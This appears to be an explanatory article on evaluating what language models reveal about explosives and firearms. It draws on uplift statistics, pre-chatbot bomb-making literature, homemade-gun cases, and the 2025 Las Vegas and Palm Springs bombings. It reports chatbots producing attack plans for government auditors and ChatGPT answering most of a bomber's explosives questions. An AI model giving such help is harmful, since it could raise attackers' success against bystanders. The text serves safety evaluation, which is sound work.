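# Using real weapons incidents to evaluate what language models reveal about explosives and firearms

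## What a weapons-knowledge evaluation measures

A weapons-knowledge evaluation tests how much a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone make or use a weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. Much of the published work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The longer abbreviation CBRNE adds explosives, but neither term includes firearms, even though attackers mostly use guns and bombs.

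Court files, public inquiries and press investigations now record cases in which an attacker questioned a chatbot before acting. In responding to these cases, evaluators need to measure three things separately: what the model knows, what it will provide, and what difference that makes to the person asking. They would conflate these if they simply copied a real conversation on the grounds that it is better than any question they could invent, or if they ignored it on the grounds that the attacker could have found the same material with a search engine.

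### Capability, disposition and uplift

Capability is what a model knows and can work out, whether or not it will say so. Disposition is what a model is willing to provide, to whom and for what stated reasons. Many researchers use "propensity" for something close to disposition. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may show while completing them. Propensity is the broader term because it also covers behaviours such as contradicting what the model knows, which is the one propensity that assessment tests. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), capability tests establish that a system could do something dangerous, but propensity tests are necessary to judge how likely harm is to follow.

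A model can score high on knowledge of weapons and low on willingness to share it. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of unsafe behaviour in models that act through software tools, compared each model's propensity score with its rating on LMArena, a public ranking of general ability. The correlation between ability and safety was about 0.10, so either one accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the other. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a very high ability rating but a much lower propensity for unsafe behaviour than most of the models rated above it. The result does not apply directly to explosives, because general ability is only a stand-in for knowledge of weapons and using tools differs from answering questions. Still, it is a good reason not to infer willingness from skill. A small model could also show the opposite pattern, agreeing to every request but getting the chemistry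 wrong.

Confusing capability with disposition does the most damage when a score is low. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that readers often cannot tell whether a model did badly because it lacked the knowledge, because the testers did a poor job of drawing the knowledge out, or because they left the safeguards on and did not try to get past them. A developer who publishes only results from the safeguarded model makes it look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets past the safeguards. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its files, the developer cannot recall it when that happens.

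Uplift is the difference a model makes to a person's chance, speed or reliability of reaching a harmful goal, compared with what they could do without it. It depends on the person as much as on the model, so it can't be measured from the model's answers alone. On a virology test in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, against 22.0% for human experts. That score measures the model's capability but not its uplift, which might be considerable for a working virologist and zero for a beginner without a laboratory.

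"What they could do without it" also needs a definition. The usual reference point is the search baseline, which is what a comparable person could find and assemble from ordinary public sources without the model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, count only the gain over public tools as uplift, and they gave participants without a model a traditional search engine. This comparison is getting harder to arrange because search engines now show AI-written answers above their links.

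Many tests have no such baseline. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that four leading chatbots all produced plans for attacks. Anthropic asked whether the exercise showed any advantage over ordinary searching. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the auditors agreed a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring a gain in speed was outside their scope. Their result is therefore evidence about capability and disposition, but it does not measure uplift.

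The same limit applies to a real attacker's chat log. The log is good evidence of disposition, since it shows how the model replied to that user on that day. It is a small sample of capability because it covers only what the user asked. It can suggest a good deal about uplift but establishes very little, because nobody watched the same person attempt the same thing without the model.

Researchers disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several rival usages. RAND, a research institute, applies the term to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next. The paper also objects that "uplift" assumes improvement, whereas a neutral term such as "treatment effect"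 also covers no change or worse performance. This objection matters for weapons because a model that gives confident, wrong instructions can lower a person's chance of success, and a study should be able to report a negative effect.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Uplift compares the success rate of people who have the model (*p₁*) with the success rate of similar people who do not (*p₀*). It can be expressed as a difference, *p₁ − p₀*, in percentage points, or as a ratio, *p₁ / p₀*.

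In an invented example, 10% of beginners reach some harmful goal with a search engine alone and 14% reach it with a model. Among more practised people, the rate rises from 50% to 70%. The ratio is 1.4 in both groups, so a headline that the model makes success "40% more likely" would be true of either. But for every hundred people who try, the model adds 4 successes among beginners and 20 among the more practised.

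So the ratio doesn't show the starting rate, and it is undefined when nobody succeeds without the model. The difference can mislead too. A rise from 1% to 5% is also 4 points, but it means five times as many successes. A careful study reports both figures and the two success rates used to calculate them.

Neither figure includes the number of people who try. Raising the success rate by four percentage points across 1,000 attempts adds 40 successes, while raising it by 20 points across 50 attempts adds 10. A small uplift for a commonly attempted kind of attack can matter more than a large uplift for a rarer one.

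Small uplifts are also hard to detect. At the conventional 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard sample-size formula gives about 90 people per group for an increase from 50% to 70%, and about 1,030 per group for an increase from 10% to 14%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel claims, which raises those numbers to roughly 150 and 1,750. A study with a few dozen participants that reports "no significant uplift" had little chance of detecting a four-point increase.

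Another difficulty is that no ethical experiment lets its participants finish the weapon, so researchers have to score something else. Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade written attack plans for accuracy, completeness and estimated likelihood of success. A better plan probably raises the chance of a working weapon, but no one knows by how much, so any estimate of uplift based on these grades is uncertain too. How much uplift should oblige a developer to strengthen its safeguards is a separate decision, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for relying on "material uplift" without specifying how much is material.

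### Why guns and bombs are a different test subject from biology

The most obvious difference is the number of attempts. The Global Terrorism Database, which the research consortium START maintains, lists more than 200,000 attacks, including over 88,000 bombings since 1970. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* uses a broader definition and counts 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020. Even on that count, bombings outnumber biological events by hundreds to one.

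The historical record suggests that bombs and guns have killed more people per attempt than biological weapons. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. They killed five people, or about one for every eight incidents. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* found 1.44 deaths per attack across all types of weapon, with explosives the most common. The usual claim that a bomb or a gun kills fewer people per attempt than a biological weapon would holds for the attack that biosecurity researchers fear, in which a contagious agent keeps spreading after its release. Evaluators of biological knowledge therefore worry about a single success that may never have happened before, while evaluators of explosives knowledge worry about a modest change in the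 outcome of attacks that people attempt often.

The availability of public information differs too. Two decades ago *Terrorist bombing*, a medical review, attributed the popularity of conventional explosives to how easily attackers could acquire them and learn how to make and use them. This raises the search baseline. If the facts are a few searches away, a model that repeats them adds little, and any uplift must come from sorting good information from bad, answering follow-up questions or saving time. A test that checks only whether a model knows a forbidden fact will miss most of that uplift.

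An advantage of evaluating explosives and firearms knowledge is that there are decades of records of bombings and shootings. Biological evaluations have to rely on expert opinion and experiments because there is almost no record of amateurs succeeding or failing. ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report (EIR)*, part of a yearly US government tally, covers explosions and bombings as well as recovered devices, threats and hoaxes.

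### Four uses of an incident

Evaluators can use an incident to choose topics, to model users and their questions, to check whether the test would have flagged the real exchange, and to estimate what people achieve without a model.

Choosing topics is the least demanding of these. WaterISAC's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the U.S.* summarises a count by ISD, a research group that studies extremism, of 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States in 2025. Firearms featured in 69% of them. An evaluation that covers only CBRN weapons would miss most of those cases, and the study by Gupta and colleagues excludes ordinary bombs and guns by design because it considers only CBRN weapons that cause at least 100 casualties. Crime statistics are enough to reveal this gap, but a chatbot case also shows the stage at which the person wanted help. If attackers ask more about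 timing or avoiding attention than about construction, a test made up entirely of construction questions would miss most of what they ask.

Evaluators can also use incidents to correct their assumptions about users. Gupta and colleagues had participants plan from the point of view of personas based on real types of attacker, each with a life history, a path into extremism and a motive. A chat log is more specific than a persona because it records the order of the user's questions, the reasons the user gave, and how the user responded to a refusal. Many evaluations are single-message tests, which score one reply to one request with no follow-up. If real users approach a subject over many messages, each fairly innocent when read alone, single-message tests represent very few of them.

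A recorded exchange lets evaluators check something that invented questions do not, which is whether the existing test, applied to the same model before the attack, would have raised an alarm. The test might have failed because it didn't cover the subject. It might also have contained the right question but scored the answer wrongly, for instance by counting hedged compliance (a response that opens with a refusal or warning and then supplies the requested content) as a refusal. These failures need different fixes. Evaluators also need to test legitimate requests, because replaying only the attacker's messages cannot reveal over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. A scoring rule strict enough to flag every message an attacker sent may also flag requests from hunters, mining engineers and crime novelists, and a model trained to satisfy that rule will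 over-refuse.

Estimating what people achieve without a model requires cases from before chatbots existed, and the estimate depends heavily on what counts as success. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies for terrorist subway bombings* examined 111 bombings from 1975 to 2017 in the Global Terrorism Database. The database counts a bombing as successful if it has tangible effects, such as a detonation that destroys property, and 77.5% met that standard. Only 20 of the 99 attacks with usable casualty figures killed anyone.

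If success means a detonation with some effect, the baseline is 77.5%, so a model could add at most 22.5 points, a ratio of 1.29. If success means a death, the baseline is 20.2%, and a model could multiply it at most almost fivefold. The same model helping the same attackers would look nearly harmless under the first definition and alarming under the second. Both baselines are also too high for a lone beginner, the person most evaluators have in mind. The database leaves out people who gave up, or whom the police stopped, before they attempted an attack, and some of the bombers it includes belonged to organisations with experience to pass on.

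Critics raise three main objections to using incidents in any of these ways. First, the cases that become public are few and unrepresentative, weighted towards attackers who got far enough to leave a record. Second, tests built from these cases prepare developers for past attacks, which involved older models and older questions. Third, an evaluation detailed enough to match a real case may reveal the information it is meant to keep from spreading. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of public reports and show them to an independent third party instead.

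## Attacks before chatbots: how self-taught makers learned

The argument over whether published instructions cause attacks is much older than chatbots. It reached Congress after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people. A Justice Department official cited a news article to a Senate subcommittee reporting that, within hours, someone had posted directions online for a bomb of the same type. The Senate voted in 1995 and again in 1996 to ban teaching bomb-making for criminal purposes. Both times, House and Senate negotiators removed the ban from the final bill, and the first time they replaced it with an order for a study.

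### What the Justice Department found in 1997

Congress asked how much instructional material the public could obtain, how much terrorists had used it, how likely they were to use it again, which existing laws applied to it, whether the country needed new ones, and how much of it the First Amendment protected. The Department of Justice (1997) gave these questions to a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and ATF.

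The committee concluded that anyone who wanted detailed bomb-making instructions could easily get them, even though most American homes had no internet connection at the time. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely about making bombs or similar weapons, and the FBI's explosives unit owned about 48 more from underground presses. A committee member found over 110 texts on a single website. Some of the useful books were legitimate works written for soldiers, farmers and road engineers.

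To find out whether criminals had used the material, investigators reviewed their case files. The evidence varied considerably in strength. A suspect in Kansas admitted that he had copied his bomb from a magazine article about an earlier murder. Three people in Oklahoma had followed a manual's recipe before the FBI arrested them. In other cases, agents had only found one or more manuals during a search. The department argued that possession alone was often "strong circumstantial evidence" of use. It also cited an ATF count showing that between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that the suspects had taken from the internet.

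The department concluded only that bomb-making literature "may play a significant role" in helping criminals, but it also reported that the FBI and ATF expected such literature to "continue to play a significant role", which implies that it already did. Bombings in the United States had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department admitted that it had no data on how much of that rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions.

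The department found a gap in the law. Prosecutors could already charge someone who passed on instructions as part of a conspiracy, or to help with a particular federal crime that then took place. They generally could not charge someone who hoped to assist a crime that never happened, or who knew what the recipient was planning and was indifferent to it. Banning the manuals was almost certainly unconstitutional, because the same facts would remain in encyclopaedias and government handbooks. In June 1997 Senator Dianne Feinstein brought the ban back as an amendment to the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, reminding colleagues that Congress had wanted the report to learn whether her proposal was constitutional.

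The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* describes a law Congress passed in 1999. It forbids anyone to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, or to distribute information about it, if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to use it for one. Ordinary publication remained legal, so the books and websites stayed available and the law can have done little to lower the search baseline.

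### What a manual in a suspect's house proves

A manual found in a bomber's house shows that he owned it. Showing that he used it and showing that he would have failed without it each require separate evidence, though people tend to assume both.

The Oklahoma case is good evidence of use, since the conspirators had followed the recipe and bought what it called for. But the FBI arrived before they had finished, so the case doesn't show whether the recipe was good enough. The department could report only that searchers found a well-known manual at the home of the man convicted of killing a federal judge, which doesn't show how much he relied on it, if at all.

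The 1993 World Trade Center bombing is the most instructive of the department's examples. Investigators found manuals in the possession of people connected with the attack, and the department inferred that the conspirators had consulted them. They probably had, since prosecutors matched formulae in the manuals to the bomb. But the appeal court's judgment in *United States v. Salameh* records that the conspirator who carried the group's "terrorist kit" into the country had already learned to build explosive devices at a training camp on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. Someone with that training may use a manual only as a reminder, so the manuals alone can't show how much they contributed to the bomb and how much the camp did.

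The same difficulty came up in Britain a generation later. *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3*, a summary by barristers at Garden Court North Chambers, reports that the public inquiry into the 2017 bombing found that the two brothers responsible had probably learned from both an Islamic State instructional video and training in Libya the year before, which they would have had even without the video.

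Proof that an attacker followed published instructions does not show that the attack depended on them. The department's report discusses a civil case against the publisher of a guide to contract killing. For the purposes of one motion, the publisher agreed that a reader had followed a number of the book's instructions in planning, committing and concealing three murders. That is strong evidence that he used the book, but it does not show that he would have given up without it, since someone had already hired him to kill.

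ATF's 34 cases similarly can't show whether literature raised anyone's chance of success, because ATF did not count the bombers who had none or the readers who never built anything. A chatbot log is better evidence than possession of a manual, because it dates each question and shows what the person did not understand. But it has no information about bombers who never asked a chatbot.

Some of the people who certainly followed instructions had accidents. In August 1996, two Massachusetts boys, aged 11 and 14, were badly burned while making an incendiary mixture from a recipe they had found online. That same month, an internet newsgroup member complained that a posted recipe had nearly blown his arms off, and another member told him to stop snivelling.

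### Whether instructions can replace practice

Michael Kenney, then at Pennsylvania State University, made accidents like these part of a general argument. In 2007 he interviewed 88 people in Britain and Spain, among them police and intelligence officers, Muslim activists, journalists, and active and former militants. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2008), he divides what terrorists need to know into two kinds. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that someone can write down as steps for a stranger to follow. *Mētis* is practical skill that people gain through repetition, and it varies from place to place. For example, a recipe is techne, but noticing halfway through that something has gone wrong depends mostly on mētis.

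Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, argues that the internet spreads technical instructions well but hands-on skill badly, which limits its value as a source of operational knowledge. Much of his support comes from officials who had worked on real plots. One former police officer compared bomb-making to assembling furniture, which is easier for someone who has done it before than for someone working from the leaflet. Two plots from 2004 fit this argument. In one, which British police broke up, the conspirators tested two devices and learned from the second's failure not to rely on that version. In the other, the Madrid train bombers acquired ready-made explosives but reportedly still tested components before the attack.

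Kenney also spent most of a day going through online manuals with an explosives adviser to the British and American governments, who called many of the recipes "absolute rubbish". The adviser thought a beginner would not spot the errors and would find it very difficult to build a working bomb from most of what the two had read. This was one expert's opinion of a handful of documents. If it holds more widely, evaluators should check whether a model corrects errors in public instructions, because doing so can raise a beginner's chance of success without disclosing anything secret.

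Guns are a partial exception. Kenney noticed that interviewees who thought terrorism was difficult tended to talk about bombs, while those who thought it was easy talked about shootings. Firing a factory-made gun takes little technical knowledge, though hitting anything under stress takes practice. Making a gun is a separate skill, which his interviews hardly cover.

Practice can also expose plotters in a way that reading does not. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a shorter article that Kenney wrote from the same fieldwork, explains that plotters have to build, test and shoot to become competent, but neighbours, shopkeepers and police may notice each of those activities. Some trainers let no one fire a weapon or set off a bomb until the last day of a course, which avoided attention but left the students with hardly any practice.

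Kenney himself reports some of the cases that are awkward for his argument. The bombers of Casablanca in 2003 and of a Cairo bazaar in 2005 reportedly built their devices from downloaded instructions. He replies that the destructive effect of such devices appears to have been limited, and that no one knows whether the makers practised. The second point is fair, but it is strange to call the effect limited in Casablanca, where the bombers killed more than 30 people.

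Anne Stenersen, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, initially took a position close to Kenney's. In *The Internet* (2008), she found a vast amount of training literature on jihadist websites but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to teach with it. She called the internet a "resource bank" for sympathisers rather than a virtual training camp. In *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'* (2013), she examined a course held on a jihadist forum in the spring of 2011. For about a month, an instructor's assistant posted lessons, set homework and answered questions.

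Forum members viewed the thread 19,198 times in a little over six months. Only 58 of them posted in it, nine posted more than ten comments each, and six submitted answers to the exam at the end of the first part. The assistant disappeared after ten lessons, and the course collapsed. No one knows whether any of the six ever built anything. The figures give a sense of how many people look at such material for each one who works at it, a comparison that ATF's count lacked.

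Stenersen draws a more worrying conclusion from this than Kenney would. She thinks the teaching on such forums matters more than the technical content, because many hobbyists fail for not knowing where to start, and a course shows them. The 2011 course was held back by its dependence on one or two people who could vanish, a problem that better-organised groups might fix. Her undated *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* reports that training material has since become easier to learn from alone, while interactive sessions have become rarer on open platforms and may have moved to encrypted ones.

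She also points to people who learned without a teacher. The far-right attacker who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011 claimed in his manifesto that he spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying recipes online, then two months making the explosives. The claim is his own and would mean studying for more than 14 hours a day, so it deserves some suspicion. But he had no known training, and his bomb worked and killed eight people. Extreme-right offenders have been more likely than jihadists to learn online. Kenney's interviews were about Islamist militants, some of whom could travel to camps abroad, so his conclusions may fit other attackers less well.

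The two researchers disagree less than they seem to, since both think that reading a recipe is rarely enough. Stenersen adds that a patient person can get the missing practice alone, and that a good teacher could help an impatient one. Neither researcher measured success rates, and both accounts omit people who tried and gave up.

### Halle and Nara

Two attackers who made their own guns show how differently self-teaching can turn out.

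On Yom Kippur in October 2019, a man tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, in eastern Germany, where about 50 people were worshipping. He had served briefly in the military and had armed himself over several years, working largely alone and from information he found online. He wrote that he wanted to prove that improvised weapons were viable. The synagogue door held, and he then shot dead a woman in the street and a man in a nearby kebab shop. His guns jammed repeatedly, and several people survived because of it. He mocked the weapons he had made on his livestream of the attack. The Higher Regional Court of Naumburg convicted him of murder in December 2020 and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

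In July 2022 a man with a homemade gun killed Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister of Japan, at an election rally in Nara. The killer had served in Japan's navy for about three years, some 17 years before the attack. Investigators said he had learned to make guns from online videos. He worked on them for more than a year, built several, and tested them in the mountains. His first shot at Abe missed, but the second, less than three seconds later, was fatal. The Nara District Court sentenced him to life imprisonment in January 2026.

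Both men found their instructions online without a chatbot and made weapons that killed, so both attacks succeeded by the loosest definition. Judged by the attackers' own aims, though, only Halle was largely a failure. The Nara killer's test shots fit Kenney's argument about practice, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to show whether the argument is right. Firing two shots at one man from a few metres is much less demanding for a homemade gun than firing repeatedly at many people.

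The outcomes also depended on how well the targets were protected. Abe was speaking in the open, and a police review later found that his security detail had left the area behind him poorly covered. In Halle, a locked door protected the worshippers. Better advice on gunmaking would not have changed the security at either site, although the Halle attacker would very likely have killed more people in the streets with a gun that didn't jam.

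### Guns from a printer

Some of the Halle attacker's weapons had 3D-printed parts, and the case drew researchers' attention to extremists trying to print guns. Rajan Basra, a terrorism researcher at King's College London, wrote in *The Future is Now* (2022) that extremists, terrorists or paramilitaries had made or tried to make 3D-printed guns in at least nine cases in Europe and Australia since 2019. Most such cases became public through arrests, so a list of them overrepresents people who talked too much or bought something conspicuous, and it cannot show how many others succeeded unnoticed.

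These guns complicate Kenney's division between the two kinds of knowledge. A gunsmith's skill in shaping a part is mētis, but when a designer puts that shape into a file and a machine reproduces it, a beginner can download some of that skill. The maker still has to get the printer to work reliably, obtain whatever it cannot make, find ammunition, and fire the gun to learn whether it is safe to hold. Each step takes time, and several risk attracting police attention.

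Hobbyists were sharing and improving these files years before chatbots were widely used. The files therefore belong in the search baseline, along with the help of other enthusiasts who were often available to answer questions.

### How high the search baseline is, and for whom

People as persistent as the attackers in Oslo and Nara could already do a lot without a language model. The Oslo attacker's account, if roughly true, allows a crude estimate of how much time a model could have saved him. He spent two weeks on study and two months on manufacture, a little under 11 weeks in total, so study was about a fifth of the project. A model that halved the study time would have shortened the project by about a tenth. It might have saved more time by preventing mistakes during manufacture, but his account gives no way to estimate that.

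Less persistent makers are harder to judge, and a model could probably make the most difference to them. Stenersen describes three men in Ohio who downloaded training videos and manuals in 2005 but apparently could not learn from them unaided. They looked for a trainer and found one who was working undercover for the FBI. A chatbot could have answered many of their questions without requiring them to trust a stranger. That would be uplift even if every fact was public, because the model would have replaced the trainer who exposed them. The company running the chatbot might have noticed them instead, depending on its monitoring.

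A model can answer questions about a failed attempt, which a printed manual cannot, though it cannot supply controlled materials or practise for someone. Some of what Kenney's interviewees called experience may consist of answers to such questions. His work does not show how much, because in 2007 only another person could give that kind of help.

These cases also matter for designing a fair comparison. If researchers give one group a model and another group a search engine for an afternoon, the search group gets a few hours for a task the Oslo attacker said he spent 200 hours on. The result may be a reasonable guide to what impatient people would gain, but it exaggerates the uplift for people prepared to spend months, because it sets the search baseline too low.

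## The Las Vegas and Palm Springs explosions of 2025

In the first half of 2025, American investigators twice reported that a bomber had asked a chatbot about explosives before the attack. The chat records show when the attackers asked their questions, whereas a manual found on a suspect's shelf doesn't show when it was read. But investigators have not published the chatbot's replies in either case, so outside experts cannot judge whether any instructions in them would work, as they could with a manual.

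### Las Vegas, January 2025

On 1 January 2025 a US Army Special Forces soldier shot himself inside a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before an improvised bomb in it exploded. Six or seven bystanders, depending on the report, had minor injuries. Fortune (2025) reported virtually no damage to the hotel, though the sheriff thought the soldier had probably planned something worse.

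Las Vegas police disclosed the chatbot questions at a press briefing on 7 January. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) quotes Sheriff Kevin McMahill as saying there was "clear evidence" that the soldier had used ChatGPT to "help plan his attack". The soldier had asked how much explosive he would need, what would set it off, and what he could buy and where. He also asked how to get a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's report on the briefing, *Police* (2025), dates the questions to 27 December, the day before he rented the vehicle.

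McMahill also said that this was the first incident he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had been used "to help an individual build a particular device". That is a stronger claim than saying it helped with planning, and the evidence police showed, which consisted of questions, did not establish it. MS NOW ran a commentary with the broader claim that artificial intelligence seemed to have "unleashed a new era of terror". The commentary cited this case and the New Orleans truck attack of the same day, in which the FBI said the attacker had worn AI-enabled glasses. Two cases are weak support for so broad a claim, and the glasses are not evidence about chatbots.

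OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. This doesn't contradict the sheriff, who was describing what the soldier used ChatGPT for, while OpenAI was describing the answers it gave. TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* (2025) noted that officials did not release those answers, so outsiders can't properly check either account. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the answers sound ordinary. McMahill was speaking less than a week into the investigation, when investigators still had a laptop, a phone and a smartwatch to search.

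Little more has come out since. Police published a 78-page review of the incident in November 2025. The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, reports that forensic staff recovered the soldier's chat history from one of his phones, but that the Defense Department classified his manifesto on 9 January, two days after the briefing. The classification ended the local investigation. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025) reports that police found the soldier acted alone and used generative AI to help plan the attack. This is the weaker and better supported of the sheriff's two descriptions.

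### Palm Springs, May 2025

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and detonated it. He killed himself, injured several other people and destroyed the clinic's building.

The public learned of the Palm Springs bomber's chatbot use on 4 June, when federal prosecutors announced charges against a man they accused of supplying him. The information comes from an FBI affidavit filed with the criminal complaint. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application showed that the bomber had researched how to make powerful explosions. He did this research three days before the alleged supplier came to stay, which puts it on 22 January, 115 days before the attack.

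The rest of the government's account concerns things a chatbot could not have provided. Prosecutors alleged that the second man shipped the bomber a large quantity of an explosive precursor, then spent two weeks at the bomber's house, where the two were "running experiments" in a garage. Agents who searched the garage after the bombing found significant amounts of chemicals used in homemade bombs. The second man allegedly paid for another shipment days before the attack. The FBI told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the bomber also had access to plenty of commercially available chemical products.

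The knowledge probably had another source too. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that the alleged supplier had been buying the precursor since October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investigators found handwritten notes at his home, including a recipe similar to the one for the Oklahoma City bomb. Directions for that type of device had reportedly been online since 1995.

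If the allegations are right, this plot needed information, materials, a place to work and time to experiment. Information mattered, because chemicals are no help to someone who doesn't know how to use them. But the bomber had more than one possible source of information, so losing the supplier would probably have set the plot back further than losing the chatbot.

No court tested any of this, because the accused man died in federal custody in June 2025, the month of his arrest, as KIRO 7 reported. Prosecutors never had to present the chat records to a jury, and no defence lawyer had the chance to dispute the FBI's reading of them.

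Press reports and the Justice Department differed on who used the chatbot. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) says in its summary that two men used a chat program to help assemble their bomb. Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* attributes the chatbot search to the alleged supplier. The Justice Department attributed it to the bomber alone, and said only that he had researched the subject. Anyone compiling a list of AI-assisted attacks from headlines could easily record the wrong user or too many users.

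### Four questions about the chatbot's part

Before saying that a chatbot contributed to an attack, an investigator would want to know whether its answers were correct, whether the attacker used them, whether he could have found the same information by searching, and whether the attack would have happened anyway. Most of these questions remain unanswered in the two cases, though to different degrees.

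Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbots' answers were correct in either case. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) describes the closest attempt to check, a small experiment in which a reporter put the soldier's 22 questions to ChatGPT again. It gave in-depth answers to 21 and refused one, which concerned setting off the explosives. This is decent evidence of ChatGPT's willingness to answer such questions that week, but not of its accuracy, because the newspaper reported no expert assessment of the answers. The replies may also differ from those the soldier saw, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. Officials did not name the program used in the Palm Springs case, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment for it.

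There is slightly more evidence on whether the attackers used the answers. Las Vegas police confirmed that the soldier bought a type of product he had asked ChatGPT about, which shows that his questions were part of a real plan. But one question was about the legal limit on buying that product, so he already had it in mind when he asked. He may have gained only reassurance that he could buy it lawfully.

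The questions about setting off the explosives are harder to connect to what happened. The explosion was much weaker than the contents of the vehicle could have produced. An official from ATF, the federal agency for firearms and explosives, said it was unclear whether the soldier had changed his mind about detonating the more powerful material or had tried and failed. If he tried and failed, bad advice from ChatGPT is one of several possible reasons. If bad advice was the reason, ChatGPT would have reduced the harm, a possibility that accounts of AI-assisted attacks rarely consider.

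The timing at Palm Springs suggests that a language model's advice may have contributed to the bomb. The bomber asked about explosions, his alleged supplier arrived three days later, and the two began experimenting. But the supplier had already been buying the precursor for more than two years, so the pair may have chosen a type of bomb before the bomber asked anything. To establish a link, investigators would need to match particular advice to the finished device. On 4 June, a second U.S. Department of Justice release quoted an FBI official saying that agents still wanted to learn "what exactly caused the explosion".

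The public record gives a fairly good answer on whether the information in the Las Vegas case was available elsewhere. OpenAI said that it was public, and Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor who studies emerging technologies, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that he could see nothing the soldier couldn't have found elsewhere. This is almost certainly true of the answers about what a person may lawfully buy. It is plausible for the technical answers, although nobody has published search results to compare with each one. In the Palm Springs case, information on the general subject of the research was certainly available, but nobody can check the specific answers because they haven't been released.

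Whether the attacks would have happened without chatbots is the question most people care about and the one an investigation is least able to settle. The soldier had deployed twice to Afghanistan and had considered carrying out his plan at the Grand Canyon instead. The ATF official said the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that military experience. The chatbot may have added very little. It is equally possible that the soldier did not want a more destructive device, since he wrote that he had no intention of killing anyone but himself.

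Both men would probably have attempted something without a chatbot. The evidence for this is stronger in the Palm Springs case because of the earlier purchases and the 16 weeks between the research and the attack. But uplift also includes reliability, and neither case rules out that one good answer helped the bomber build a better bomb.

### If the information was already public

One could argue from OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT gave the soldier no uplift, because everything it returned was already on the internet and he could therefore have done the same things without it. OpenAI didn't quite make this argument, but Maynard came close. He thought the exchange fell below his threshold for concern, and said he would worry if a chatbot had produced hard-to-get information about a biological weapon.

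This argument has considerable merit, because it is wrong to blame a model for an attack when it only repeated the first result of an obvious search. The argument also guards against the common mistake of treating an alarming chat log as a measure of how much the model helped. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, pointed out that people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago.

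Still, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person using a search engine has to assemble the information as well as find it. Suppose ten public documents describe how to do something, but they disagree and only two are right. A model that picks out the correct version and explains it has used only public information, but it has also done the part that a beginner is worst at. Kenney's explosives adviser expected beginners to miss the errors in online manuals, so this is a realistic worry for bombs in particular.

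The argument would also make the test pointless. Nearly everything a person needs to know about conventional explosives is public somewhere, so if public availability ruled out uplift, no model could give uplift for an ordinary bomb, even by patiently teaching someone to make one.

Gunkel thought that ChatGPT differed from a search engine in its speed and interface, because someone using a search engine has to open and read the results. In the newspaper's experiment, ChatGPT dealt with all 22 questions in less than eight minutes, or under 22 seconds each. Nobody timed a person answering them with a search engine, but if we guess ten minutes for each, ChatGPT would have saved the soldier around three and a half hours.

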